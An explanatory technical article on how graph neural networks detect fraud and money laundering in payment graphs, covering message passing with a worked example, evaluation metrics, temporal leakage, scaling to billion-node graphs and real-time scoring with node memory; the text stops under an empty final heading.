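# Explaining Fraud and Money-Laundering Alerts from Graph Neural Networks on Large Payment Graphs

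## How a graph neural network flags an account

Graph neural networks (GNNs) are machine-learning models for networks of nodes joined by edges. To score a node, a GNN combines the node's own data with that of its neighbours, and then with that of the neighbours' neighbours. In work on financial crime, the nodes are usually accounts and the edges are payments. The model gives each account or payment a score between 0 and 1. A score above a set threshold raises an alert, and the bank blocks the payment or sends the case to an investigator.

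Fraud takes money by deception, for instance with a stolen card. Money laundering moves the proceeds of a crime to hide their origin. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša et al., 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that 0.8 to 2 trillion US dollars are laundered each year, and notes that most laundering escapes detection.

### Why the links matter

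Textbooks divide money laundering into placement, in which the proceeds enter the financial system; layering, in which transfers between accounts obscure their origin; and integration, in which the criminal spends them as if they were legitimate. Each layering transfer can look ordinary, with a plausible amount and accounts in good standing at both ends. The pattern of transfers reveals the layering, and no single payment record contains that pattern.

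Organised fraud leaves similar traces. *Graph Learning-Empowered Financial Fraud Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes circular lending, in which companies lend to one another in a closed loop, without a business reason, to inflate their assets or siphon off funds. *Graph neural networks for financial fraud detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes graphs that link accounts with similar device use, which can reveal that one fraudster is using many names.

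Investigators call a known shape of laundering or fraud a typology. Altman and colleagues built AMLworld, a simulator that generates artificial payments and plants laundering among them in eight shapes:

| Typology | How the money moves |
|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays two or more others |
| Fan-in | Two or more accounts pay one |
| Gather-scatter | One account collects from several, then pays out to several |
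| Scatter-gather | One account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same final account |
| Simple cycle | Money passes along a chain and returns to its starting account |
| Random | Money passes along a chain of accounts under the launderer's control and does not return |
| Bipartite | A set of input accounts pays a set of output accounts |
| Stack | A bipartite pattern with one more layer of accounts |

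These shapes are weak evidence on their own, because a payroll run is also a fan-out and a shop's takings are also a fan-in. Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* that the patterns are common in innocent payments, so a detector has to learn which combinations matter. *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents another simulator, lists fan-in and fan-out under both normal and suspicious behaviour.

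Not all laundering payments form a pattern in the graph. In the largest low-crime data set from AMLworld, only 19,461 of about 100,600 laundering payments belong to one of the eight patterns. The rest are payments such as wages and supplies that a criminal business makes with dirty money. Egressy and colleagues found that their models caught most of the payments inside patterns, but that lone illicit payments were very difficult to identify. The case for graph methods therefore rests on detecting layering and is weaker when criminals simply spend the money.

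### The payment graph and a worked example

A payment graph is a network whose nodes are accounts, and sometimes cards, devices or addresses, and whose edges are payments or shared details. Each payment edge points from payer to payee and records the amount, currency and payment type. One account can pay another many times, so two nodes may have several edges between them. Such a network is called a directed multigraph.

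A temporal graph has a timestamp on each edge, so that scoring can be restricted to earlier events. Some researchers instead use a sequence of snapshots, one for each period, which loses the order of payments within the period. That order matters because money cannot leave an intermediary before it arrives.

In a small example, account A sends 9,000 euros to each of three accounts, M1, M2 and M3, on day 1. On day 2 each of them forwards 8,800 euros to account B, so B receives 26,400 of the 27,000 euros and each intermediary keeps 200. The accounts also make and receive ordinary payments. M1 receives a salary of 2,400 euros from an employer, E, on day 1, M2 buys groceries for 60 euros, and B pays 950 euros in rent on day 3. Any one of the six large transfers could be a car sale or a family loan, but together they form a scatter-gather with three intermediaries.

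### Message passing by hand

Most GNNs for this task share a scheme that the field calls message passing. Each account v starts with a state h₀(v), a list of numbers that describe it. Each layer t of the network then updates every state in two steps, which Egressy and colleagues write in essentially this form:

aₜ(v) = AGGREGATE { hₜ₋₁(u), e(u,v) : for every account u that paid v }

hₜ(v) = UPDATE ( hₜ₋₁(v), aₜ(v) )

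e(u,v) is the data for the payment from u to v, such as its amount. AGGREGATE is any function that ignores the order of its inputs, such as a sum or a maximum. UPDATE merges the result with the account's previous state.

In the worked example, each account's state is a single number that starts at 1 if the account opened in the past month and 0 otherwise. Only A is new. Each message is the payer's state plus the amount in tens of thousands of euros. AGGREGATE sums the messages, and UPDATE adds that sum to the old state.

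In the first layer, M1 receives 1 + 0.90 from A and 0 + 0.24 from its employer, and its state becomes 2.14. The states of M2 and M3 each become 1.90. B receives 0.88 three times, and its state becomes 2.64. B's state does not yet depend on A, so it would still be 2.64 if A's account were ten years old.

In the second layer, the intermediaries pass on their updated states. B receives 2.14 + 0.88 from M1 and 1.90 + 0.88 from each of M2 and M3, a total of 8.58, so its state rises from 2.64 to 11.22. If A were an old account, B's state would rise only to 8.22. The difference of 3 comes from A's marker, which reaches B once through each of the three intermediaries.

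In general, a network with L layers can draw only on nodes within L steps of the account it is scoring (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026, *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*). This region is the score's receptive field, and it can grow very quickly with each added layer.

A real network is larger than this toy, and its weights, which determine how much each number counts, come from training on labelled examples. The GNNs whose running times Altman and colleagues report have two layers and a state of 64 numbers per account.

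### Scoring accounts and scoring payments

Node scoring turns the final state of an account into a probability. In the example, let the score be σ(0.5 × h₂ − 5), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the end of day 2 the accounts stand as follows:

| Account | Start | After one layer | After two layers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
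| M1 | 0 | 2.14 | 4.28 | 0.05 |
| M2, M3 | 0 | 1.90 | 3.80 | 0.04 |
| B | 0 | 2.64 | 11.22 | 0.65 |

With a threshold of 0.5, B raises an alert. If A's account were old, B would score 0.29 and pass unnoticed.

Timing also affects the result. If the three transfers reach B one after another on day 2, B scores 0.05 after M1's payment, 0.23 after M2's and 0.65 after M3's. A detector that uses only the transfers made so far can raise the alert only when the last one arrives.

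A single bank sees even less of the graph. If A and the intermediaries hold their accounts elsewhere, B's bank records three incoming payments but not the earlier payments that funded them, and B scores 0.09. Altman and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on their simulated banks, using decision trees with graph measurements as inputs. Models that the banks trained jointly generally did better than models each bank trained alone, and the gain was larger when the banks also pooled their payment graphs.

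The table also shows that A, the source of the money, has the lowest score, because messages travel only in the direction of payment and nobody has paid A. Egressy and colleagues fix this with reverse message passing, which adds a separate aggregation over outgoing payments. On an artificial test that required counting outgoing payments, it raised a standard network's F1 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, out of 100) from 44 to 99.

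The basic scheme also cannot distinguish one source from three. If three unrelated new accounts replaced A, each paying 9,000 euros to one intermediary, every number for B would stay the same. Egressy and colleagues add numbered labels that separate repeat payments by one neighbour from payments by several, and a marker on the account at the centre of the calculation. Together with reverse message passing, these raised F1 for finding scatter-gather patterns to 97, against 68 without the marker. On AMLworld's laundering data, nearly all of a two-layer network's gain, from 28.7 to 57.2, came from the labels and reverse message passing rather than the marker.

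Edge scoring rates a payment instead of an account. The last step of the network combines the states of the payer and payee with the payment's own data and returns one probability for that payment. This suits a bank deciding whether to release a payment, while a node score is better suited to reviewing a customer. Some work classifies whole subgraphs. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) presents Elliptic2, a data set of Bitcoin activity for this task.

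### Measuring a detector when crime is rare

Illicit payments are rare. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,177 illicit payments among the 5,078,345 in a widely used AMLworld data set, or 0.10%. Across the six public AMLworld data sets, the rate ranges from 1 in 807 to 1 in 1,948.

Such rarity makes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, nearly useless. Take a million payments of which 1,000 are illicit, and compare three detectors:

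| Detector | Illicit payments caught | False alarms | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Loose | 600 | 9,990 | 98.96% | 1.0% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Tight | 600 | 999 | 99.86% | 0.1% | 60% | 37.5% |

The detector that flags nothing has the best accuracy. Recall is the share of illicit payments that the detector catches. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, so it determines how many of an investigator's cases are useful, about one in eighteen with the loose detector and three in eight with the tight one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low.

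The false positive rate is the share of innocent payments that the detector flags. It barely separates the two working detectors, because 1% for the loose one and 0.1% for the tight one both look small. ROC-AUC, a popular measure, has the same problem. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1.0. The tight detector raises a tenth as many false alarms as the loose one, but this shifts the curve by less than one hundredth of the plot's width.

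PR-AUC instead measures the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows that a random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the share of positives, so the baseline here is 0.001, or 0.1%. Shahbazi and colleagues report a PR-AUC of 64.85% for their best GNN and 38.46% for XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the same input features. Both scores are hundreds of times the baseline, but the two methods still produce many false alerts.

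Many researchers conclude that PR-AUC is always the better measure when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They rewrite the two measures in a common form:

ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [ FPR(t) / F(t) ]

The threshold t runs over the scores of the illicit payments, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at t, F(t) is the share of all payments that score above t, and π is the share of illicit payments. Dividing by F(t) gives a false alarm near the top of the ranking more weight than one further down, whereas ROC-AUC weights both equally. The choice between the two metrics therefore depends on which errors matter most, and the rarity of illicit payments is not enough to decide it.

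The weighting in PR-AUC suits a bank whose investigators can open only the top few hundred cases a day. Where missing a case is the more serious error, McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC. They also prove that, for a model with well-calibrated scores, PR-AUC favors improvements in groups with higher positive rates once the gap in rates is wide enough. In one of their simulations, two groups had positive rates of 5% and 1%, and selecting models by PR-AUC worsened the ranking within the 1% group. A bank that picks its detector this way could serve some groups of customers worse than others without noticing.

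Card fraud has reliable labels because cardholders report purchases they did not make, but nobody reports successful laundering. An apparent false alarm in a bank's records may therefore be a crime that no one caught, and no measure can correct for this. This is the main reason researchers rely on simulated payments, where the origin of all the money is known.

### An early test on Bitcoin

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the field's first large public test, a graph of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions released with Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Each node is a transaction, and each edge is a flow of money from one transaction to the next. Elliptic labelled 2% of the transactions as illicit and 21% as licit, based on who initiated them, and left the rest unlabelled. Weber and colleagues trained their models on the first 34 of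 49 time steps and tested them on the last 15.

The two-layer GNN had an accuracy of 0.961 (equal here to micro-averaged F1), but its F1 on the illicit class was only 0.628, and it missed almost half of the illicit transactions. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an illicit-class F1 of 0.788 when its inputs included statistics on each transaction's immediate neighbours. Without those statistics its F1 fell to 0.694, which suggests that the links were informative even for a model that was not a GNN. A dark market closed partway through the test period, and every method performed badly afterwards.

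Later studies used the same data and split, but published results on this data set may be too high for two reasons. First, Šafář and colleagues worked out what more than 90% of the anonymised input features mean and found that many describe the whole history of a Bitcoin address as of one date after the test period had ended. The training data therefore contained information from the future, which a temporal graph is meant to exclude. Second, addresses recur on both sides of the split, so a model can score well by memorising them. The comparison between the forest and the GNN used the same flawed inputs.

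### Why a score is not a reason

B's score of 0.65 in the toy network came from a sum short enough to check by hand. A's new account contributed 3 of the 11.22 points, which pushed the score over the alert threshold. A trained network offers no such breakdown, because it combines dozens of numbers per account, across every neighbour within reach, through learned weights and curved functions into a single number. Different situations can also produce the same score. Under the basic scheme, for example, B gets 0.65 whether the money comes from one person or three strangers.

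Several parties may ask for more than the score. The investigator at the bank needs to know which payments to open and, above all, that the trail leads back from B through three accounts to A. The bank must also state its grounds for suspicion in the suspicious activity reports (SARs) it sends to the financial intelligence unit, a national body. The route of the 26,400 euros counts as grounds, but a model score of 0.65 does not. The supervisor, the public authority that inspects the bank, looks across thousands of alerts and might ask whether account age, which decided this one, also drives alerts against ordinary people who have just opened an account.

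The customer may be B, or M1, who receives a salary and has had a transfer blocked. They want to know what they did wrong, but the bank is not always allowed to tell them.

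## Why cost grows with the size of the payment graph

In the toy network, B's score depends on seven payments: three from the intermediaries, three from A, and M1's salary. In a real payment graph, the same two-layer calculation can involve hundreds of payments, or payments from most of a bank's customers if one neighbour is an electricity company. Banks and payment platforms use shortcuts to reduce the computation, and each shortcut leaves out some of the evidence.

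### How the receptive field grows

Suppose each account has d payments to or from other accounts, and messages travel in both directions. One layer brings in d neighbours. Each of them has about d neighbours of its own, so the second layer adds about d², and layer L adds about d to the power L. The receptive field then holds about

d + d² + … + dᴸ

accounts, and the last term makes up most of the total.

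The AMLworld data set that Shahbazi and colleagues used covers only 18 days and contains 4,487,133 payments between 518,573 accounts, or about 17 payments per account, counting both sent and received. The formula gives about 300 neighbours at the second step, 5,200 at the third and 1.55 million at the fifth, which is three times the number of accounts. It overcounts because many paths lead to the same account, but a five-layer network could still draw on much of the graph to score a single customer.

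Hubs make the growth far steeper. If 100,000 customers each have nine links to other customers and one to the same electricity company, the average number of links is about 11, so the formula predicts about 120 accounts at the second step. In fact, two steps from any customer reach all 100,000, because they all link to the company. The formula fails because a link is more likely to lead to any given well-connected account than to any given ordinary one. The expected number of links at the far end is the average of the squared degrees divided by the average degree, which here is about 9,100.

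If messages travelled only from payer to payee, a company that never pays its customers would not connect them to each other. Reverse messages do connect them, so although they made Egressy and colleagues' network much better at counting outgoing payments, they also increase the computation it needs. An exchange both receives and sends payments, so it connects its customers even without reverse messages.

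### What neighbour sampling leaves out

Neighbour sampling caps this growth by using at most a fixed number of neighbours at each step. With limits of 15 and 10, an account has at most 15 + 15 × 10 = 165 sampled neighbours. With limits of 25, 15 and 10, the maximum is 25 + 375 + 3,750 = 4,150. The maximum doesn't depend on how many payments an account has, so hubs no longer drive the amount of computation. It does still grow with depth. With a limit of 10 at every step, six layers need up to 1,111,110 neighbours.

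However, the sample may miss the payments that matter. Suppose B is a shop with 300 incoming payments, three of which come from M1, M2 and M3. If the model draws 15 of the 300 at random, the chance that it includes at least one of the three is 14%. The chance that it includes all three is about 1 in 10,000, so the model's input almost never contains the full scatter-gather, even though the bank's records do.

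Many temporal models take the most recent neighbours instead. *FAST* (Cai, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for training such models faster, uses the ten most recent at each of two layers. This suits fraud that unfolds within hours, but a patient launderer can easily push an older transfer out of the sample by making ten small purchases.

With random sampling, two runs on the same account can use different payments and return different scores, so a bank that wants to explain an alert months later has to store the sampled payments as well as the score.

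A network needs more layers to cover a longer laundering chain. Suppose A's money passes through four intermediaries before reaching B, five payments away. A two-layer network that scores B covers only the last two payments, so A's new account cannot affect the result. A five-layer network would cover the whole chain, but at ten neighbours per step it needs up to 111,110 neighbours for each score. Cai and colleagues describe two layers as standard, and the best network of Shahbazi and colleagues has three. A launderer can add an intermediary for a small fee and some delay, but the extra layer needed to cover it multiplies the bank's work by ten.

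The end of a long chain may still look suspicious, for instance because the last intermediary forwards the money within an hour. The alert is then based on two payments and does not lead back to A. On simulated data, researchers can measure how much of a criminal ring the sampled neighbourhood contains.

### Why timestamps multiply the work

On a graph without timestamps, a network can calculate M1's state once per layer and reuse it for every account that M1 has paid. So two layers over the 4.49 million AMLworld payments need about 9 million messages.

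Timestamps prevent this sharing. When M1 pays B on day 2, M1's state must include the transfer from A on day 1 and nothing that M1 receives later. A payment that M1 makes on day 5 needs a different state for M1. The model therefore has to build a separate past-only neighbourhood for each end of every payment. With limits of 10 and 10, this means as many as 220 sampled neighbours per payment, or 987 million for the whole data set, which is 110 times the work of the version without timestamps.

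Some of the raw data can still be shared, although the calculated states remain specific to each moment. On a graph of Bitcoin transactions, Cai and colleagues found that 84% of the node entries in their sampled neighbourhoods were repeats. Removing the duplicates cut the data sent to the graphics processor (GPU) from 612 to 160 gigabytes, and keeping the most frequently used entries on the GPU cut it further to 114 gigabytes.

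For a fixed neighbour limit, total computation grows in proportion to the number of payments. *Temporal Sheaf Neural Networks with Dynamic Orthogonal Transport* (2026) gives its model's computation as the number of timestamped edges times the neighbour limit times the dimensions of the model's states, and the measured training times rose roughly in proportion to the number of edges.

A bank can restore shared computation by rebuilding the graph only once a day, but B's score on day 2 would omit the transfers that arrived that morning. It can also keep a running summary of each account's past, called node memory, to avoid rereading old payments.

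### How future payments leak into a score

Past-only neighbourhoods are slow to build and easy to get wrong. In the example, A sends 9,000 euros to M1 on day 1, and M1 sends 8,800 euros onward on day 2. A detector that scores the first transfer on a graph of the whole week can also use the second, which reveals the scheme. In the bank's live system, the second transfer has not happened yet when the first is scored, so the detector does well in the test but worse in use. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) calls this look-ahead bias and warns that any feature computed on the full graph can introduce it.

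Shahbazi and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by building a separate graph for each period. The training graph contains only training payments, the validation graph adds the validation payments, and the test graph contains everything. The model can therefore still score a payment from early in the test period using payments made at its end. They also describe computing each account's features, such as its number of payments and average amount, over the whole data set, so even the training examples include information from later days. XGBoost received the same features, but only the graph networks could also use the connections in the test graph. Their PR-AUC of 64.85% may therefore be higher than a bank would get in live use.

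Smaller leaks come from the order in which test software processes events. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) audits a public benchmark in which models predict how strongly each node will interact with others over a coming period. It describes three leaks:

- The software processes events that carry the same timestamp as the prediction before it makes the prediction.
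- It also handles events in batches, so later events from the same batch can get in early.
- It feeds the correct answers back to the models immediately after each evaluation, before anyone could have known them.

Methods that add up recent edges gain most from leaked edges. If those edges cover the whole period to be predicted, the sum is exactly the answer. Models with node memory may gain little, so leakage can change which method appears best as well as raise scores. Payment records with a date but no time of day are especially prone to the same-timestamp leak.

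Software can test for leaks automatically. Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, an anti-money-laundering system for instant euro payments, states the rule as an equation:

f(e, E) = f(e, { e′ in E : time of e′ < t })

Here e is a payment at time t, E is the full stream of payments, and f is any feature computed for e. The equation requires f to have the same value whether it is computed from the full stream or only from what came strictly before t. The test generates artificial payment streams, replaces every event at or after t with a different one, and checks that no earlier value changes. It catches both wrong time windows and faulty database queries because it doesn't require knowing where a leak might be.

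A second set of tests checks that the feature code for historical data and the code for live scoring return identical values. Together, the two sets of tests found three errors that human code reviewers had missed. One gave each account a past payment it had never made, another confused incoming with outgoing payments, and the third included payments from the same millisecond in a history that should have contained only earlier ones. Strictly speaking, only the third leaks information from the future, but Abolfadl expects all three would have inflated the reported performance.

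Investigators' verdicts can also leak future information into training. If investigators settle a March case in June, the bank should not use that verdict to train a model it tests on April's payments. Abolfadl's system uses a label only if the decision came before the cut-off date. It also leaves a one-day gap between the training and test periods. The original plan was a 30-day gap, but that would have removed 79% of the usable data.

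### Splitting the graph between machines at eBay

The largest payment graphs do not fit in the memory of one ordinary machine. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report the effects of splitting eBay's graph in *xFraud*, which presents a fraud detector with an explanation component. The graph's nodes are transactions, buyers, payment tokens, email addresses and shipping addresses, and each edge links a transaction to one of its details. The largest version covers seven months and has 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion edges.

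Rao and colleagues' network has six layers, but edges run only between transactions and details. Each link between two transactions therefore takes two steps, and six steps reach transactions three links away. Their "full" graph is itself a sample. They started from all the fraudulent transactions and a random selection of innocent ones, then expanded up to eight steps with at most 512 neighbours at each step. Nodes have about three edges on average, so the limit mainly trims hubs, such as warehouses that receive parcels for many buyers.

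The first speedup came from a simpler sampler. An earlier design kept similar numbers of each type of node in every sample, which takes a lot of computation in such a sparse graph. Plain neighbour sampling made scoring 5 times faster on a graph of 8.9 million nodes and up to 7 times faster on one of 289,000. The ROC-AUC was essentially unchanged, at 0.869 against 0.868 on the larger of the two graphs. The older sampler could not handle the billion-node graph.

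The choice of database mattered even more. On the graph of 8.9 million nodes, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 45 minutes with a database that served one request at a time and 1 minute with a database that served many at once.

For the billion-node graph, Rao and colleagues divided the work between 8 machines and then between 16. They compared their detector with GAT, a standard attention-based GNN, and GEM, a design from Alibaba. The table also gives average precision, a close relative of PR-AUC:

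| Model | ROC-AUC, 8 machines | ROC-AUC, 16 machines | Average precision, 8 machines | Average precision, 16 machines | Seconds per epoch, 8 machines | Seconds per epoch, 16 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.430 | 0.421 | 62.7 | 33.1 |
| GEM | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.456 | 0.436 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| xFraud | 0.907 | 0.889 | 0.594 | 0.521 | 70.5 | 38.7 |

Doubling the number of machines nearly halved the training time. It also cut xFraud's ROC-AUC from 0.907 to 0.889, slightly below GEM's, and its average precision by 12%. Rao and colleagues attribute the loss to splitting the graph, because each machine held only one part and ignored edges to the others. That explanation is plausible, but adding machines also changes training in other ways, and each figure is an average of only two runs.

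If software assigns accounts to K machines at random, a payment stays intact only when both of its accounts land on the same machine, which happens with probability 1/K. On average, one payment in eight stays intact with 8 machines, and one in sixteen with 16. The scatter-gather in the example has five accounts, so with 8 machines the chance that all five land on the same machine is 1 in 4,096.

Rao and colleagues did better than random by first clustering the graph into 128 pieces of related nodes. But they then assigned the pieces to machines by size, ignoring the links between them.

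Rao and colleagues measured accuracy on an easier task than live detection. They first used simple rules to remove low-risk transactions, then kept only 1% of the remaining innocent ones for training and testing. Together, these steps raised the share of fraud from 0.016% to 4.33%. Without the sampling, they estimate that one in three flagged transactions would be fraudulent when the detector catches 10% of the fraud.

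### Larger graphs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on graphs without individual timestamps has mostly tried to recover what is lost when the graph is split. *LPS-GNN* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a system from Tencent, processes a graph of 100 billion edges in 10 hours on a single GPU. METIS, the standard program for splitting graphs, works best on graphs of up to about 10 million nodes, and its parallel version has handled 240 million.

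LPS-GNN first groups nodes by having each one repeatedly adopt the most heavily weighted label among its neighbours, then uses METIS to balance the group sizes. To make up for the edges cut between groups, it builds a small summary graph in which each group is a single node, and gives every account a description of where its group lies in that graph. In tests on detecting cheating users, precision improved by up to 11.94% over baseline models. LPS-GNN uses a single GPU, but it also relies on Tencent's computing cluster to split the graph.

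Liu, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning*, split the graph into pieces that overlap. Their graph links billions of users and past risk events, such as suspicious cash withdrawals, and changes daily. They argue that risk often spreads through accounts with few connections, which are easily cut off when the graph is split. Each machine therefore receives copies of some neighbours with few connections from other pieces, up to a fixed limit, and training pushes the copies of an account towards the same state. Intermediaries in a laundering chain often have few connections too, although Liu and colleagues tested the method on credit risk, not laundering.

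*GraphFAS* (2026) describes Alipay's system for networks with hundreds of millions of users. Its developers found end-to-end GNN training too slow for producing features at that scale, so the system first combines neighbours' data by fixed rules and then trains a separate model on the results. It now processes millions of accounts a day. Liu and colleagues object that fixed rules cannot adapt to the risk in question, and Cheng, Yao and colleagues point out that such methods rely heavily on neighbours being alike. Launderers who recruit ordinary account holders violate that assumption.

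Graphs with individual timestamps are harder to scale, and the largest published examples are smaller:

| System | Graph | Size | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFraud | eBay transactions | 1.1 billion nodes, 3.7 billion edges | 70 seconds per epoch | 8 machines with one GPU each |
| LPS-GNN | Tencent network | 100 billion edges | 10 hours in total | One GPU, plus a cluster for splitting |
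| FAST | Timestamped Bitcoin transactions | 24.5 million nodes, 122.9 million edges | 46 minutes per epoch | One GPU |
| KONTOGRAPH | Simulated euro payments with timestamps | 6,576 accounts, 937,731 training payments | 18 minutes for five epochs | One GPU |

An epoch of FAST on the Bitcoin graph takes about 150 times as long per edge and per GPU as an epoch of xFraud. The comparison is rough because xFraud scores only its labelled transactions, while FAST predicts each new transaction in turn.

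Cai and colleagues found that copying sampled neighbourhoods from main memory to the GPU took up to 78% of temporal training time. The Bitcoin graph's features take up 94.5 gigabytes, while their GPU has 40 gigabytes of memory. FAST reduced the time per epoch from 6,824 seconds to 2,784 without losing accuracy by copying less data and speeding up graph operations. At that rate, the ten epochs they ran still take almost eight hours.

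Adding machines can slow the training of a temporal graph neural network. An account's memory depends on its earlier payments, processed in order, and the accounts at the other end of those payments may be stored on another machine. *DepTGL* (2026) measured this on data from a question-and-answer website with fewer than a million timestamped events. With the usual method of dividing the work, one machine processed 2,341 events per second, while three machines together processed only 464. Communication between machines took about 83% of the training time.

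In DepTGL, each machine locally replays the recent events it needs, and the machines exchange data about 26 times per epoch, compared with 3,215 for the usual method. DepTGL processed 2,882 events per second on three machines, only 26% more than the 2,284 on one.

Another approach is to update only what has changed. *Coden* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) uses a fixed rule to spread each new edge's effect to nearby nodes, and refreshes the model's states only when the accumulated change passes a threshold. Zhu and Luo tested it on a citation graph of 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion edges, adding the edges in 21 steps. Training and prediction took 3.3 hours per step on one GPU, compared with 98.3 hours on four GPUs for TGL, an established system. Coden was also slightly more accurate, and most other temporal models ran out of memory. A bank that scores every payment as it arrives would need far more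 than 21 updates. A threshold that ignores small changes could also miss a single transfer that completes a ring.

With node memory, the model can score a payment without rereading past payments, but training is slower. On KONTOGRAPH's simulated payments, training took 1,094 seconds with memory and 155 without.

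## Storing the past to score payments in milliseconds

Node memory slows training, but this is tolerable because training runs in the background, whereas scoring happens while a customer waits. The time available for scoring depends on the type of payment, and the law sets it for some types.

### How long a detector has

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) gives an instant euro transfer ten seconds. The clock starts when the payer's bank receives the order. Within that time the payee's bank must make the money available and confirm this to the payer's bank. If no confirmation arrives, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account. The rule applies at every hour of every day, and it takes effect in stages:

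| Provider | Must receive instant transfers by | Must send them by |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the euro area | 9 January 2025 | 9 October 2025 |
| Payment and e-money institutions in the euro area | 9 April 2027 | 9 April 2027 |
| Banks in other EU countries | 9 January 2027 | 9 July 2027 |
| Payment and e-money institutions in other EU countries | 9 April 2027 | 9 July 2027 |

Abolfadl points out that the rule removed both the overnight window in which banks had analysed the day's payments for laundering and the delay before settlement, when they could still recall the money. Banks had relied on both.

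Ten seconds is also too short for a person to review a case. The regulation's preamble acknowledges this for sanctions. Banks used to check both parties to each transfer against asset-freeze lists. These checks flagged very many transfers, most of them wrongly, and banks rejected the flagged instant transfers because staff could not verify them in time. The regulation replaced these checks with a check of every customer at least once a day. It leaves anti-money-laundering duties in place, so when a detector raises an alert during an instant transfer, the bank must either stop the payment based on the score or let it go and investigate afterwards.

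The detector gets only a small part of the ten seconds, which also cover both banks' work and the messages between them. Abolfadl set a P99 latency limit of 200 milliseconds, meaning that 99 of 100 requests must finish within that time. Card payments leave about as little time. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the card-fraud model of the payments company Ant International, which has 250 milliseconds to collect its data, compute a score and return a decision.

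Reading the payment graph live can use up all of that time. *BRIGHT* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2022) timed a conventional GNN on eBay purchases. Fetching the neighbours from a graph database took 114 milliseconds on average, and the P99 latency of the whole calculation was 251 milliseconds on a GPU. The test database held only 0.7 million nodes, whereas eBay had trained xFraud on a billion-node graph.

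### Node memory step by step

*Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) presents the Temporal Graph Network (TGN), a model developed at Twitter that avoids most of this reading. TGN keeps a vector s for each account, 172 numbers long in the paper's experiments. The vector starts at zero and changes with every event that involves the account, even after training has ended.

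Suppose account i pays account j at time t. TGN first computes a message for the payee:

mⱼ(t) = MSG ( sⱼ(t⁻), sᵢ(t⁻), Δt, e(i,j) )

Here t⁻ is the time just before the payment, Δt is the time since the account's last update, and e(i,j) is the data for the payment. The payer gets a similar message. Rossi and colleagues used a simple MSG that joins the inputs end to end.

If j has several payments in the same batch, TGN combines their messages into one:

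m̄ⱼ(t) = AGG ( mⱼ(t₁), …, mⱼ(t_b) )

It then updates the memory:

sⱼ(t) = MEM ( m̄ⱼ(t), sⱼ(t⁻) )

MEM is a small recurrent network whose trained weights determine how much of the old vector to overwrite.

To score a payment, TGN turns memory into an embedding, a vector that describes the account at that moment:

zⱼ(t) = sum over recent neighbours k of h ( sⱼ(t), sₖ(t), e(k,j), vⱼ(t), vₖ(t) )

The v terms are data about the accounts themselves, and h is a learned function. A final layer computes the score from the embeddings of the payer and payee.

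The worked example needs only simple versions of these functions. Let each memory be a single number. The opening of A's account counts as an event and sets A's memory to 1, while all other memories start at 0. The message is the payer's memory plus the amount in tens of thousands of euros, and MEM adds the message to the payee's old memory. (TGN also updates the payer, which the example leaves out.)

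| Day | Payment | Message | Payee's memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pays M1 9,000 euros | 1 + 0.90 | M1: 1.90 |
| 1 | Employer pays M1 2,400 euros | 0 + 0.24 | M1: 2.14 |
| 1 | A pays M2 and M3 9,000 euros each | 1 + 0.90 | M2 and M3: 1.90 |
| 2 | M1 pays B 8,800 euros | 2.14 + 0.88 | B: 3.02 |
| 2 | M2 pays B 8,800 euros | 1.90 + 0.88 | B: 5.80 |
| 2 | M3 pays B 8,800 euros | 1.90 + 0.88 | B: 8.58 |

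After day 2, B's memory holds 8.58, the same total that reached B in the second layer of the earlier network. That network needed all seven payments to compute the total, while each memory update used one payment and the stored numbers of two accounts. A's marker still accounts for 3 of the 8.58, although no update to B's memory involved A directly.

Memory also reduces the computation needed to cover long chains. Each payment passes on what the payer's vector contains, so A's marker can reach B through four intermediaries without the five layers that a network without memory needs. The marker may be weak by then, because MEM overwrites part of the vector at every step. Zhu and Luo note that recurrent models have a limited memory horizon and handle interactions from long ago poorly.

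Rossi and colleagues tested TGN by predicting future edits on Wikipedia, posts on Reddit and retweets on Twitter. On the Wikipedia data, memory raised average precision by nearly 4 points but made the model about three times slower. With memory, TGN needed only one layer, whereas an earlier model without memory lost more than 10 points when reduced from two layers to one. None of these tests involved payments, but Abolfadl also measured a gain from memory on simulated euro transfers.

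### Why memory lags behind the payments

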